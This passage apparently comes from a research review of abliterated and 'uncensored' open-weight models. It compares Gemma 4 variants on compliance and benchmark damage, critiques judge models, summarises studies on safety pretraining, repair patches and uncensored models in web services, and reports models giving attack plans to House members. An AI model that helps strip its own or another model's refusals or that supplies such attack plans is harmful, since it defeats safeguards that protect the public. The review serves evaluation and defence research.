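KL divergence was no better at predicting compliance, with a rank correlation of 0.17 across the twelve variants. It was better at predicting damage, as variants with higher values tended to lose more on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of about 0.7. Young, by contrast, found almost no relationship between KL divergence and benchmark changes in his 56 edited models. Much of the 0.7 correlation comes from three variants with values above 0.5, and it falls to about 0.4 among the other nine. A high KL divergence may therefore identify a badly damaged variant,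 but a moderate one is a weak guide to damage.

The publishers' labels were equally uninformative. Four contributors used Heretic or a modified version of it, and their variants complied with 72.5% to 85.8% of the requests and lost 0.2 to 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro. OpenYourMind called its variant both "abliterated" and "uncensored", yet seven of the other nine abliterations complied more often and lost fewer points on MMLU-Pro. OpenYourMind had said that its method was meant for larger models and that this release was a trial. heterodoxin's variant complied least often of the ten, but it was made with an old version of its tool.

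### The publishers' own figures

Some model cards include figures that can be checked against these results. TrevorJS reports in *gemma-4-12B-it-uncensored* that the model refused 6 of 100 requests in one set and 14 of 686 (2.0%) in a mixture of other sets. According to DreamFast's judge, the same variant failed to comply with 57 of 400 requests (14.3%).

Most of this gap comes from copyright requests, which account for 44 of the 57 failures. Without them, the variant failed to comply with 13 of 300 requests, or 4.3%, which is between TrevorJS's two figures. Eight of the twelve variants complied with fewer copyright requests than the original did. They probably failed to recall the lyrics, and the judge counted invented ones as refusals, since an edit that removes refusals is unlikely to have made them refuse more of these requests.

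wangzhang, in *gemma-4-12B-it-abliterix*, used a Google model as a judge and reports 26 refusals in 100. DreamFast's figure for this variant is 125 in 400, or 31.3%, but leaving out the copyright requests brings it to 26.7%. Two people using different judges and different requests therefore got nearly the same result. This is much better support for a publisher's claim than a longer test by the same publisher would be.

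wangzhang also retested a competing variant. zaakirio, in *gemma-4-12b-it-uncensored*, reports 23 refusals, and wangzhang attributes that count to Heretic's keyword detector. wangzhang's judge counted 51 in 100. wangzhang had an interest in the outcome, since the comparison made the abliterix variant look better, but at least used the same requests and judge for both.

The claim of "0% hard refusal" on the card for OBLITERATUS's *gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED*, a variant of a smaller Gemma model, is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because DreamFast found that the model complied with only 72.0% of requests. A "hard" refusal may exclude vague or broken answers. The card also describes a third version, and DreamFast doesn't specify which version it tested.

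The KL divergences on model cards can be even more misleading. DreamFast checked ten of these figures in *Gemma 4 E4B*, an earlier comparison of 23 variants of that smaller model. The cards gave 0.0006 for the variant abliterix and 0.119 for apostate, suggesting that apostate had changed the model about 200 times as much. When DreamFast measured both in the same way, abliterix had 0.0536 and apostate 0.0036, so abliterix had changed it about 15 times as much. The other eight cards gave values 2.8 to 5.9 times higher than DreamFast's, largely because their publishers had used different requests from the same collection.

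### A mathematics score in three parts

On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, huihui-ai's variant solved 66.9% and the original model solved 82.0%. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* divides the score into parts that suggest that the gap has an explanation other than severe damage to the model's arithmetic from the edit.

The variant never reached a final answer on 317 problems, or 24.0% of the total. It kept reasoning until it ran out of its allotted space. It answered the remaining 76.0% and got 88.0% of those right. Multiplying the two gives the headline score:

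0.760 × 0.880 = 0.669

The original answered 92.4% of the problems and got 88.7% of those right, for a score of 82.0%. If huihui-ai's variant had finished as many problems as the original and still got 88.0% of them right, it would have scored 81.3%. By this estimate, unfinished reasoning accounts for more than 14 of the 15 points it lost.

| Publisher | Problems unfinished | Correct among those answered | Headline score |
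|---|---|---|---|
| Google (original) | 7.6% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| jwest33 | 19.6% | 88.9% | 71.4% |
| huihui-ai | 24.0% | 88.0% | 66.9% |
| OpenYourMind | 38.2% | 86.0% | 53.1% |

DreamFast goes too far in treating the score on answered problems as the model's true mathematical ability, because the models didn't all answer the same problems. A variant may be more likely to get stuck on difficult problems, so the ones it answers would be easier on average. OpenYourMind's variant lost more than 22 points on each of two reasoning and knowledge tests but only 2.7 on the mathematics problems it answered. It may have kept most of its mathematical ability while losing other abilities, or it may have finished mostly easy problems. Comparing two models only on the problems both answered would help show which explanation is right.

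A model that never stops reasoning is also of little use to someone who needs an answer. The three separate numbers show what went wrong, but the headline score is closer to what a user would experience. However, that score depends on how much space the tester allows, since some of the unfinished responses might have reached an answer with more space.

The smaller Gemma model finished every answer on this test but did not always use the required format. One variant gave the right number on 81.0% of the problems but put it in that format on only 60.4%. A strict scoring program would score the same answers more than 20 points lower than a lenient one would.

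### Keyword matching and the judge model

DreamFast also ran a keyword classifier on every HarmBench response. Its compliance rates differed from the judge's by up to 13.3 points, with errors in both directions. The rate for huihui-ai's variant was 76.5% by keywords and 89.8% by the judge. For wangzhang's variant, it was about 77% by keywords and 68.8% by the judge. The two variants were therefore nearly equal by keywords, although the judge's rates were 21 points apart.

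The classifier overcounted compliance for wangzhang's variant, possibly because some responses avoided stock refusal phrases but contained nothing useful. GLM-5.2 had instructions to reject such answers.

For huihui-ai's variant, DreamFast attributes the opposite error to compliance that the model paraphrased or placed in its long reasoning. Responses without a final answer may also have contributed. The judge counted 53 more of this variant's responses as compliant than the classifier did. At least 39 of the responses the judge accepted had no final answer, which would explain most of the difference if the classifier treated them as failures.

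The classifier was even less reliable when the models ran with reasoning mode on, overstating the compliance of the two adapters by 16 to 19 points. The compliance rate it reported for Google's unedited model rose from 18.8% to 33.5% when reasoning was turned on, even though the weights were identical.

DreamFast calls the judge's verdicts trustworthy but reports no comparison with human labels. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* made that comparison for its own judges. The judge suits the task better than the classifier because it can assess what a response contains, but this doesn't show how often it is right. Its errors may also favour some variants over others, as the classifier's did.

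### Responses with no final answer

The scoring of unfinished responses affects the top of the ranking. huihui-ai's variant gave 80 HarmBench responses with no final answer, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals, so it must have counted at least 39 of the unfinished responses as compliance. It could do so because it read the reasoning, where a model may write out the harmful content before it gets stuck.

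*Gemma 4 12B Unified* doesn't report how many unfinished responses counted each way, but its totals limit the possible numbers. The table shows what would happen if only finished answers could count as compliance.

| Publisher | Published rate | Responses with no final answer | Possible rate from finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai | 89.8% | 80 | 69.8% to 80.0% |
| TrevorJS | 85.8% | 64 | 69.8% to 84.0% |
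| Ilya626 (general adapter) | 79.5% | 0 | 79.5% |

Under this stricter rule, any of the three could come first. huihui-ai's variant would lose at least 9.8 points, and TrevorJS's at least 1.8.

Either rule can be reasonable. A person who runs a model at home can usually read its reasoning, so a risk assessment should include harmful content there. But if an application hides the reasoning, that person would see nothing, and a test of useful answers should count the response as a failure. Publishing both rates would let readers choose the one that suits their question.

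The adapter finished all its responses, but it was also tested under different conditions. DreamFast says the adapter's 79.5% compliance rate came with the reasoning mode on, whereas the ten abliterations and the original, which had a compliance rate of 21.0%, ran with the model's default setting. DreamFast warns that results with the reasoning mode on "mean nothing" without a test of the original in the same mode, and gives only the unreliable keyword figure of 33.5% for that test. The adapter clearly complied more than the original, but its exact place among the abliterations is uncertain.

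### How firm the ranking is

huihui-ai's variant complied with 359 of the 400 requests and TrevorJS's with 343, a difference of 4.0 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples of requests, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 4.5 points:

1.96 × √(0.898 × 0.102 / 400 + 0.858 × 0.142 / 400) ≈ 0.045

The margin is larger than the difference, so on this calculation the order of the top two could be due to chance.

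Both variants received the same 400 requests, however, so a paired comparison, which uses only the requests where the two verdicts differ, would be more precise. huihui-ai's variant has 16 more compliant responses, and the published totals allow anywhere from 16 to 98 differing verdicts. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if 66 or fewer verdicts differ. DreamFast doesn't report the number, but anyone could count it from the published responses.

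Even if the first-placed variant's lead were significant, it would mostly reflect copyright requests, which accounted for 12 of the 16 extra responses. The variant was mainly better at reproducing lyrics and passages, or at producing text that the judge mistook for them. Similarly, jwest33's variant ranks in the middle largely because it complied with only 24 of the 100 copyright requests.

Repeating a test can also change its result. When DreamFast ran the general adapter twice with the same settings, the verdicts matched on 96.5% of the 400 requests, so about 14 changed. In the test of the smaller Gemma model, two repositories had identical weights, yet one complied with 397 requests and the other with 394. Because the weights are identical, the three extra refusals must come from variation in how the models generated their responses or how the judge classified them, although DreamFast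 describes the two as differing in safety.

GLM-5.2 was the only judge, so it is unknown how much a different one would change the scores. In Sokhansanj's test, switching judges raised the variants' average compliance by about 6 points, more than the gap between the top two here. The large differences would probably remain under a different judge, since an error of a few points couldn't close the gap between heterodoxin's variant, at 45.8%, and huihui-ai's.

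DreamFast also lists faults in the tests. In the first attempt at the mathematics test, 92% of the responses were empty because of the way the program presented the problems. An arithmetic fault in the software made the KL divergence of all twelve variants an invalid number. In the earlier test, 108 of the original model's 400 HarmBench responses were blank because of failed connections, and outdated data made one KL divergence about 600 times too high. DreamFast found these errors partly by comparing results that should have been similar. A publisher who tests one variant once is much less likely to notice them.

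### The files tested and the files people download

The scores for Ilya626's adapters don't describe the complete models that Ilya626 published. Ilya626 made those by merging the adapters into the original model's weights, which means users need only one set of files. Because the merge used 16-bit precision, rounding erased most of the adapters' changes.

The format that Ilya626 used can store 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing in between. If an adapter changes a weight from 1 to 1.0009, the format rounds it back to 1. The two adapters' changes were about a tenth of the smallest step that the format could record. DreamFast therefore expects the merged models to behave almost like Google's original, and tested the adapters by loading them separately at higher precision. The 79.5% compliance rate comes from testing the general adapter this way, and the merged version may refuse nearly as much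 as the original.

DreamFast also had to repair some variants before they would run. Six of those based on the 12-billion-parameter model had faulty configuration files, and one used outdated names for some of its tensors. DreamFast fixed these problems without changing any weights. In the earlier test, seven variants lacked some of their tensors, which DreamFast copied from Google's model. The repairs made a fair comparison possible, but the scores don't reflect that an ordinary user might be unable to load some variants as downloaded.

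The gap was wider in two of DreamFast's tests of larger Qwen models. DreamFast converted the published file of HauhauCS's Qwen3.5 27B variant to another format and ran the capability tests at 4-bit precision, according to a copy of the report on the website of FriendliAI, a model-hosting company. DreamFast accepted that this lowered the scores but argued that the differences between variants would remain. For a later model, DreamFast reconstructed the weights from a quantized copy, according to Featherless' *Qwen3.6 27B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive Safetensor Benchmark* (2026). Reconstruction can't restore the precision that quantization removed, so a tester can't tell whether a small difference from the original comes from the edit or from quantization.

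The Gemma tests avoided this problem by using 16-bit weights throughout, so they provide no evidence about the smaller copies that many people run at home.

### The evaluator's connection to Heretic

DreamFast both tests and publishes abliterated models, including two made with Heretic. Its *qwen3-8b-heretic* had 5,202 downloads in a month, and the model's card lists 13 refusals in 100 and a KL divergence of 0.0838. The other is *gemma-3-12b-it-heretic-v2*. Neither was in the Gemma 4 tests, but DreamFast has an interest in Heretic's reputation and had already sided with Heretic in the dispute over copied code.

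This interest is most relevant where the report responds to a Reddit user's claim that abliteration with Heretic leaves models "socially lobotomized", meaning less able to understand social situations. DreamFast says the claim is refuted because the clearly damaged variants lost 3.8 to 5.5 times as much on academic tasks as on everyday ones.

The results are evidence against general social damage, but they don't refute the claim. On a sarcasm test, which DreamFast calls the most socially demanding task in the set, coder3101's Heretic variant lost 16.9 points and llmfan46's lost 6.2, while two others made with Heretic or a modified version of it changed by less than a point. Also, the everyday tasks are multiple-choice questions about common sense, and none involves a conversation with a person.

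Little suggests that the connection affected the measurements. DreamFast published Heretic's poor results along with its good ones, and the variant with the highest compliance rate came from another method. DreamFast also invited Ilya626 to comment on the findings and included the full reply.

### The same publishers on a smaller model

The comparison of Gemma 4 E4B variants, which preceded the test of the larger model, helps to show whether a publisher or tool performs consistently. The smaller model has about 4.5 billion parameters. Six of the publishers or tools appear in both tests:

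| Publisher or tool | Compliance, E4B | Compliance, 12B | Change in MMLU-Pro, E4B | Change in MMLU-Pro, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (original) | 30.8% | 21.0% | | |
| abliterix | 100.0% | 68.8% | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| TrevorJS | 99.3% | 85.8% | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| huihui-ai | 98.3% | 89.8% | −2.1 | −5.6 |
| coder3101 | 93.8% | 81.0% | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| apostate | 85.8% | 45.8% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| OBLITERATUS | 72.0% | 60.8% | −11.7 | −10.8 |

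Compliance on the smaller model was a poor guide to compliance on the larger one. The abliterix variant of the smaller model complied with every request, while its variant of the larger model left nearly a third unfulfilled. The compliance rates of the two apostate variants differed by 40 points. Damage to academic knowledge was more consistent. OBLITERATUS did heavy damage to both models, and most of the others did little.

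Part of the fall in compliance comes from changes in the test. DreamFast turned reasoning mode on for the smaller model, arguing that "a reasoning model without reasoning is a different model", but left the larger one on its default setting. The judge also seems to have applied a different rule to copyright. It found that the smaller original model complied with all 100 copyright requests and the larger one with only 56. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* states that the larger model refuses such requests less than the smaller models do, but these figures suggest the opposite. The later test probably required genuine lyrics, while the earlier one accepted any attempt.

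These changes don't explain everything, because the abliterix variant's compliance still fell from 100% to 73.3% when the copyright requests were excluded. The contributor, wangzhang, had chosen a moderate edit for the larger model and passed over a version with 15 refusals in 100 because it changed the model more. A tool's results therefore depend on the contributor's choices as well as the original model, so a good score for one release is weak evidence about the next.

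Some of the 23 variants hadn't lost their refusals at all. DreamFast classifies 16 as abliterations, three as abliterations with further training and four as neither. Contributors had trained two of those four to imitate the reasoning of Claude or Gemini. Another was modified to hedge its opinions less and kept most of its refusals. The fourth was labeled uncensored but complied with exactly as many requests as Google's original, 123 of 400. Its publisher had used the same type of training as Ilya626, so rounding during a merge may have erased the changes too, although DreamFast didn't test for that.

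Popularity was a poor guide to quality. Although the OBLITERATUS variant had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next most popular, it was among the most damaged. It lost 20.9 points in mathematics and gave 24 empty responses on HarmBench. DreamFast credits its popularity to the story that an AI agent had built it and to the online following of Pliny the Prompter, who promoted it.

A newer test gave similar results for OBLITERATUS. 0dev's *Abliterlitics Benchmarks 8 Uncensored Qwen 27B Variants Across 167 GPU Hours*, an unsigned summary of DreamFast's work on a Qwen model, describes the OBLITERATUS variant as the most heavily edited of the eight, with 841 of 850 tensors changed. That variant got stuck in its reasoning in 44.8% of its responses. The variant with the highest compliance rate, 82.2%, came from a publisher who was not in either Gemma test.

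## A study of 20 models on judges and resistant safety training

DreamFast relied on a single judge model for all 5,200 verdicts in *Gemma 4 12B Unified*. An earlier study, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, compared several judges with human labels and tested whether some kinds of safety training survive abliteration better than others. Researchers from the University of Mannheim and other institutions published it in October 2025. They abliterated ten models and gave all 20 systems, the originals and the edited versions, the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

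Seven of the ten models have 1.7 billion parameters and share the design of SmolLM2, an open-weight model, so they differ mainly in their training. One of the seven is SmolLM2, and the other six come from a project that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining*. The remaining three, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 9B, are widely used. Sachin Goyal is an author of both *Safety Pretraining* and this study, so the study isn't a fully independent assessment of the training method.

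### Safety training that starts in pretraining

Instead of leaving safety to later training, Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text itself, in four ways.

The researchers first filtered the web pages. Two classifiers gave each page a risk score from 0 to 5, and they used the higher score. The strictest filter kept only pages that scored 0.

Filtering also discards useful knowledge, such as the history of atrocities. To keep some of it, the researchers had a Llama model rephrase harmful pages to explain the subject and why it was sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racist violence. The rephrased collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

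For tagging, they inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so the model learned to associate such text with the marker. As the model writes, a separate program can check how likely the marker is to come next and discard any wording that makes the marker likely. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave that program out, but the model may still have learned to distinguish harmful text from other text more clearly.

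Finally, they turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also rewrote these dialogues as educational articles about moral questions.

The full recipe reduced the compliance rate, which Maini and colleagues call attack success rate, from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. These figures are for the model before any attempt to remove its refusals.

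### Which models kept refusing

The Mannheim team applied the same edit with the same settings to all ten models. ChatGPT-5 then labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The table shows how refusals of harmful requests changed.

| Model | Safety measures in pretraining | Effect of the edit on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | None of the four | Sharp fall |
| Raw data | None of the four | Fall |
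| Filtered | Filtering | Fall |
| Rephrased | Filtering, rephrasing | Large fall from the highest starting point |
| Rephrased with refusals | Filtering, rephrasing, refusal dialogues | Smaller fall |
| Rephrased with tags | Filtering, rephrasing, tags | Small change |
| Full recipe | All four | Smallest change of the six project models |
| GLM-4 | Not examined | Fall |
| Llama 3.3 | Not examined | Largest fall of the three widely used models |
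| Qwen3 | Not examined | No fall |

The rephrased model refused more harmful requests than any other model before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals. A high refusal rate on an ordinary safety test beforehand is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's refusals will survive an edit.

The researchers suggest that a model trained mainly to use certain forms of refusal may rely on one compact internal pattern, which abliteration can suppress. Training on several kinds of safety data might spread refusal across more patterns, so that suppressing one leaves others intact. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure how each model represented refusal.

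The researchers also claim that "refusal-only interventions are the most fragile", but none of the six project models relied on refusal dialogues alone. The two models trained on these dialogues also had filtering and rephrasing, and both resisted the edit better than the rephrased model without the dialogues. The claim makes more sense for models that learn to refuse only after pretraining, as SmolLM2 and the raw-data model presumably did. Both of those lost refusals, so the results support adding safety material earlier, but they don't show that refusal dialogues add little protection.

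The order of the best models is uncertain too. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, and the paper gives no error bars. The full-recipe model's name on Hugging Face also suggests that it received a different version of the later instruction training than the other five did. Its lead may therefore come from that training as well as from the combination of measures.

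Qwen3's result is better evidence about the Mannheim team's edit than about the model, because the team made one attempt with fixed settings, whereas contributors can try many edits and keep the best. huihui-ai has published an abliterated version of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although its test was too crude to show how far refusals fell.

Other conventionally trained models have shown little resistance to abliteration. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, tested five for the security company Alice and found that abliteration raised their compliance with 110 harmful requests from 5.8% to 98.0%. Alice sells protection against this risk, but the change is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain.

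### Choosing a judge

To validate the automatic judges, two people labelled all 20 models' responses to 10 of the requests, without seeing which model had written each one. They agreed on 195 of the 200 responses and settled the other five. The researchers then compared the judges' labels with the final human labels.

| Judge | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | About 0.98 |
| GLM-4 | About 0.79 |
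| Keyword classifier | About 0.75 |
| Smaller open-weight models | Weaker or inconsistent |
| gpt-oss-20b | Negative |

The keyword classifier tended to overcount refusals because it flagged standard disclaimers in otherwise helpful answers. Smaller judge models often missed refusals that were indirect or came with some help. Responses that gave general safety advice without openly declining were also hard to classify.

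Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20b has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-4. Its negative correlation means its counts tended to fall where the human counts rose, which may indicate a fault in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers.

These correlations compare how many refusals each judge counted for each model, so errors on individual responses can cancel out. If a person marks only the first two responses as refusals and the judge marks only the third and fourth, both count two refusals despite disagreeing on all four responses. The comparison also covers only 10 different requests, so even ChatGPT-5's high score doesn't show that it would do as well on other subjects.

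Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure that compares individual verdicts and corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard, the judge model he used in his own follow-up study, scored 0.61, and judges trained specially for the task scored about 0.81.

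### When a judge treats originals and variants differently

In a separate test, the Mannheim team had models judge whether responses, including their own, were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all responses to harmful requests as refusals, even where ChatGPT-5 found that the model had answered. With abliterated systems, several models instead counted too few refusals.

This combination would exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose the original model refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests and its variant refuses 20. If the judge counts 48 refusals for the original and 12 for the variant, refusals appear to fall by 36 instead of 20. A publisher who used that judge would report an inflated result without fabricating any data.

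Checking a judge only on unmodified models wouldn't reveal the problem. Young cites a study of six unmodified models in which keyword matching came within 5.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge for each model. In his own tests, which included edited models, keyword counts differed from WildGuard's by an average of 7 points per model. The errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out across the set, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar variants.

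Anyone comparing community variants therefore needs to use the same judge for all of them and the original, and to have people check responses from both the variants and the original. Refusal counts from two model cards that used different judges can't be used to rank the models reliably. A stronger judge can be cheap. The Mannheim team paid $5.07 for 2,000 verdicts from ChatGPT-5, about a quarter of a cent each, although long reasoning responses would cost more.

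### Resistance to one edit and resistance to further training

The Mannheim team did not test whether its resistant models would also withstand fine-tuning, which may change much more than the pattern that abliteration targets. Partial resistance to abliteration might deter a casual user, but it doesn't make the refusals permanent, because someone who fails to abliterate a model can still fine-tune it.

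Studies from 2026 tested how well safety pretraining survives later training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that first saw safety material at different points in pretraining. Introducing it 20% of the way through was among the safest choices at every stage they tested, including after harmless training on mathematics problems. Models pretrained only on filtered text were the least safe, possibly because a model that has never seen harmful material can't recognise it. The Mannheim result for filtering alone is consistent with this.

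Safety text may help a model keep its refusals even when added late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two copies of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety text, after both received the same later training. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the copy trained on safety text lost fewer refusals on all three sets of requests.

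But a deliberate attempt to remove refusals is a harder test than ordinary later training. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 conference paper, reports such a test on 1.7-billion-parameter models. Its researchers inserted short comments on safety throughout the pretraining text, which taught the models to assess the preceding text. This substantially reduced, but did not eliminate, the success of fine-tuning attacks.

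Developers can also train a finished model to withstand abliteration. Young's review of this work includes a defence that cut one abliteration attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 10%. But a defence against one method of attack may not work against another. With defences against harmful fine-tuning, abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on a similar model, compared with 99% without any defence.

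Young's experiments show that a model's apparent resistance to abliteration can depend on the editing method. In two model families, conventional abliteration lost more of its effect on a newer release than a newer editing method did. In a third family, the newer method seemed to lose more. Each comparison relied on a single run of the newer method, so the pattern is tentative, but a developer who had tested only one method could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

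Before publishing weights, developers can train on several kinds of safety data, then try to undo that training with different edits and with fine-tuning. The Mannheim team recommends including such edits in routine safety tests and releasing intermediate versions of models for other researchers to study. Most of the evidence for safety pretraining comes from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been shown to work as well in the much larger models where a loss of refusals would matter most.

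### Repairing a model after someone has changed it

Organisations that download a fine-tuned model usually can't repeat its pretraining. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) propose a patch for them that works roughly like abliteration in reverse. They identify a safety-related pattern in the original chat model and strengthen it in models derived from the original. The patch needs no further training, and one small file can serve many variants of the same model.

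Han and Takahashi looked for test cases among Hugging Face models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and chose four original models with many derivatives. Together these had about 2,700 derivatives, which a keyword filter reduced to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, training method, data and safety. The researchers read the best-documented cards and picked a varied set by hand.

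The final 14 models were the original Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B chat models, eight relatives of the Llama model and four of the Qwen model. This selection favours well-documented models, so its averages don't represent Hugging Face as a whole. The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better, for the original models and their relatives.

| Test | Llama original | Llama modified | Llama patched | Qwen original | Qwen modified | Qwen patched |
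|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Safe responses to cyber-misuse requests | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answers to harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The modified Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests, while the Qwen models lost none. The Llama average overstates the damage from fine-tuning because one of the eight Llama models is Meta's pretrained model from before chat training, which scored 17.5 points below the chat model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

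The set also includes an abliterated Llama model. It scored only 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests and slightly above it on cyber misuse. In other studies, abliteration changed compliance by tens of points, so either this edit was unusually weak or the tests didn't detect its effect.

The judges' frequent disagreement gives some reason to doubt the test results. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict of three judge models, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. Any two of them agreed between 36.2% and 53.5% of the time. Judges choosing at random between two labels would agree about half the time, although some items allowed other labels. Using only one of the three judges could turn the patch's measured safety gain into a loss. The researchers had no human labels and treat the sizes of the changes as rough estimates.

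On these measurements, the patch raised the modified Llama models' score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, which put it above the original's. It recovered about 55% of the drop in their average score across all four tests, but none of the lost knowledge and reasoning. Three of the eight did worse overall with the patch than without it.

The main drawback was that the patched models refused more harmless requests. One alternative version of the patch raised the Qwen models' cyber-misuse score by 26.8 points, but lowered their score on harmless requests by 21.8 and on knowledge and reasoning by 12.8. The small Llama models had little measured ability to lose, so a test on 27-billion-parameter Qwen models better indicates how much the patch reduces capability. In that test, the patch improved the harmful-request score by 5.6 points and lowered the knowledge and reasoning score by 2.5.

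Han and Takahashi designed the patch for organisations that want their models to refuse harmful requests, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from removing it. The information in the patch could help people weaken refusals, so the researchers plan to release it in stages after a review of possible misuse.

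## Evidence of use in crime and the April 2026 demonstration to Congress

Tests with harmful requests show what an altered model will answer, but not whether criminals use one. The largest attempt to find out is *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which four computer scientists in the United States released in August 2025. They identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found 98 of them in use by 52 web services. Most of these services offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

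Few of the 11,598 models were listed as abliterated, and none of the reported cases below is a documented crime committed with an abliterated model. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried such models and got answers when they asked for attack plans. Nobody reported checking whether the answers were correct.

### Tracing models through their relatives

The researchers used the links between models to find altered ones that a keyword search would miss. A model card often lists the model's parents or training data, which can reveal an unlabelled alteration. For example, the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists a training set known to contain harmful text.

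The researchers collected 17,104 language models and 1,309 related datasets, then mapped which ones derived from which. Using descriptions and tags, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safety-trained, and they also labelled 171 datasets. They trained a neural network on these examples to classify the rest. It used the descriptions of each model and its relatives, so a model with an uncensored parent and toxic training data would probably be classified as uncensored too.

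The network matched the researchers' labels for 98.9% of the labelled models left out of its training, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. But the researchers based those labels on what publishers had written, so the figure doesn't measure how the models behave. The network also mostly sorted models that a keyword search had already found, since about 92% of the collected models came from searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work).

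### What the 11,598 models are

Most of the models are compressed copies of other models.

| How the publisher made the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Compression | 8,647 |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 |
| Merging | 744 |
| Abliteration | 548 |

Abliteration is counted as less than 5% of the total, but its true share is higher because compressed copies of abliterated models are counted under compression.

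The list also includes unaltered models. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a pretrained model without any moderation and had almost 20 million downloads. The study's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Seven models, released by Mistral and EleutherAI themselves, account for around 40% of these. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

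To check the classifications, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 safety-trained ones. They drew only 48 models at random and then added the models from which those derived, according to the methods section, although the introduction describes the 84 as a random sample. They identified refusals with a keyword classifier that used 227 refusal phrases. By this measure, the uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests and the safety-trained models 23.1%. Abliterated models answered 68.0%, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from.

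The researchers concluded that all 84 models were uncensored, although by the keyword classifier's count they declined nearly a third of the requests on average. The classifier may have counted too many or too few refusals, as it did in DreamFast's tests.

### Links to working services

The researchers next looked for web services built on these models. They began with 853 that advertised uncensored AI and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind only 65, by reading settings pages and user discussions or by monitoring the data the services sent to a browser. Of these 65, 52 used at least one model on the researchers' list.

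This is good evidence that real services use the models, but the researchers use "malicious" broadly, to cover hacking but also adult role-play and erotic stories, which are legal in many countries. Of the 52 services, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking or malicious code and 8 erotic stories, with some offering more than one. Most seriously, the researchers report that 29 of the 37 role-play services included character prompts that people could use for child sexual abuse content.

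Muah.AI, one of the role-play services, ran on renamed, compressed copies of two Dolphin models, whose makers remove refusals by fine-tuning. The service reported more than 14,000 active users, and the researchers found 183 accounts whose users reported paying for it. They cite a news report that hacked data from Muah.AI contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The company had begun removing such prompts, but some users disguised theirs.

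The researchers found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. They classed only 14 as malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories, and considered most of the others benign. Those 14 and the 43 web services they classed as malicious total 57, far fewer than the "hundreds of malicious applications" in the paper's abstract.

A search of three underground forums found 32 relevant posts. Twenty of them promoted applications, including WormGPT. Its seller claimed to use GPT-J-6B, an original model released before abliteration existed. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for such services. The posts show interest and intent but don't record any completed crimes.

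The study doesn't report how many of the 98 models behind the web services were abliterated. The most common, MythoMax-L2-13b, was used by 18 services and dates from 2023, the year before abliteration began. About 71% of the services also offered safety-trained or closed models, so removing the uncensored models from Hugging Face wouldn't necessarily have shut those services down.

### What House members saw

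On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration by NCITE, the research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. Members and NCITE's students typed requests about attacks and explosives into AI models, which gave detailed answers, according to NCITE (2026). The models came from American and foreign developers, but the presenters concealed their names, according to a Politico article reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

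NCITE also gave reporters an example from its research. Users had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

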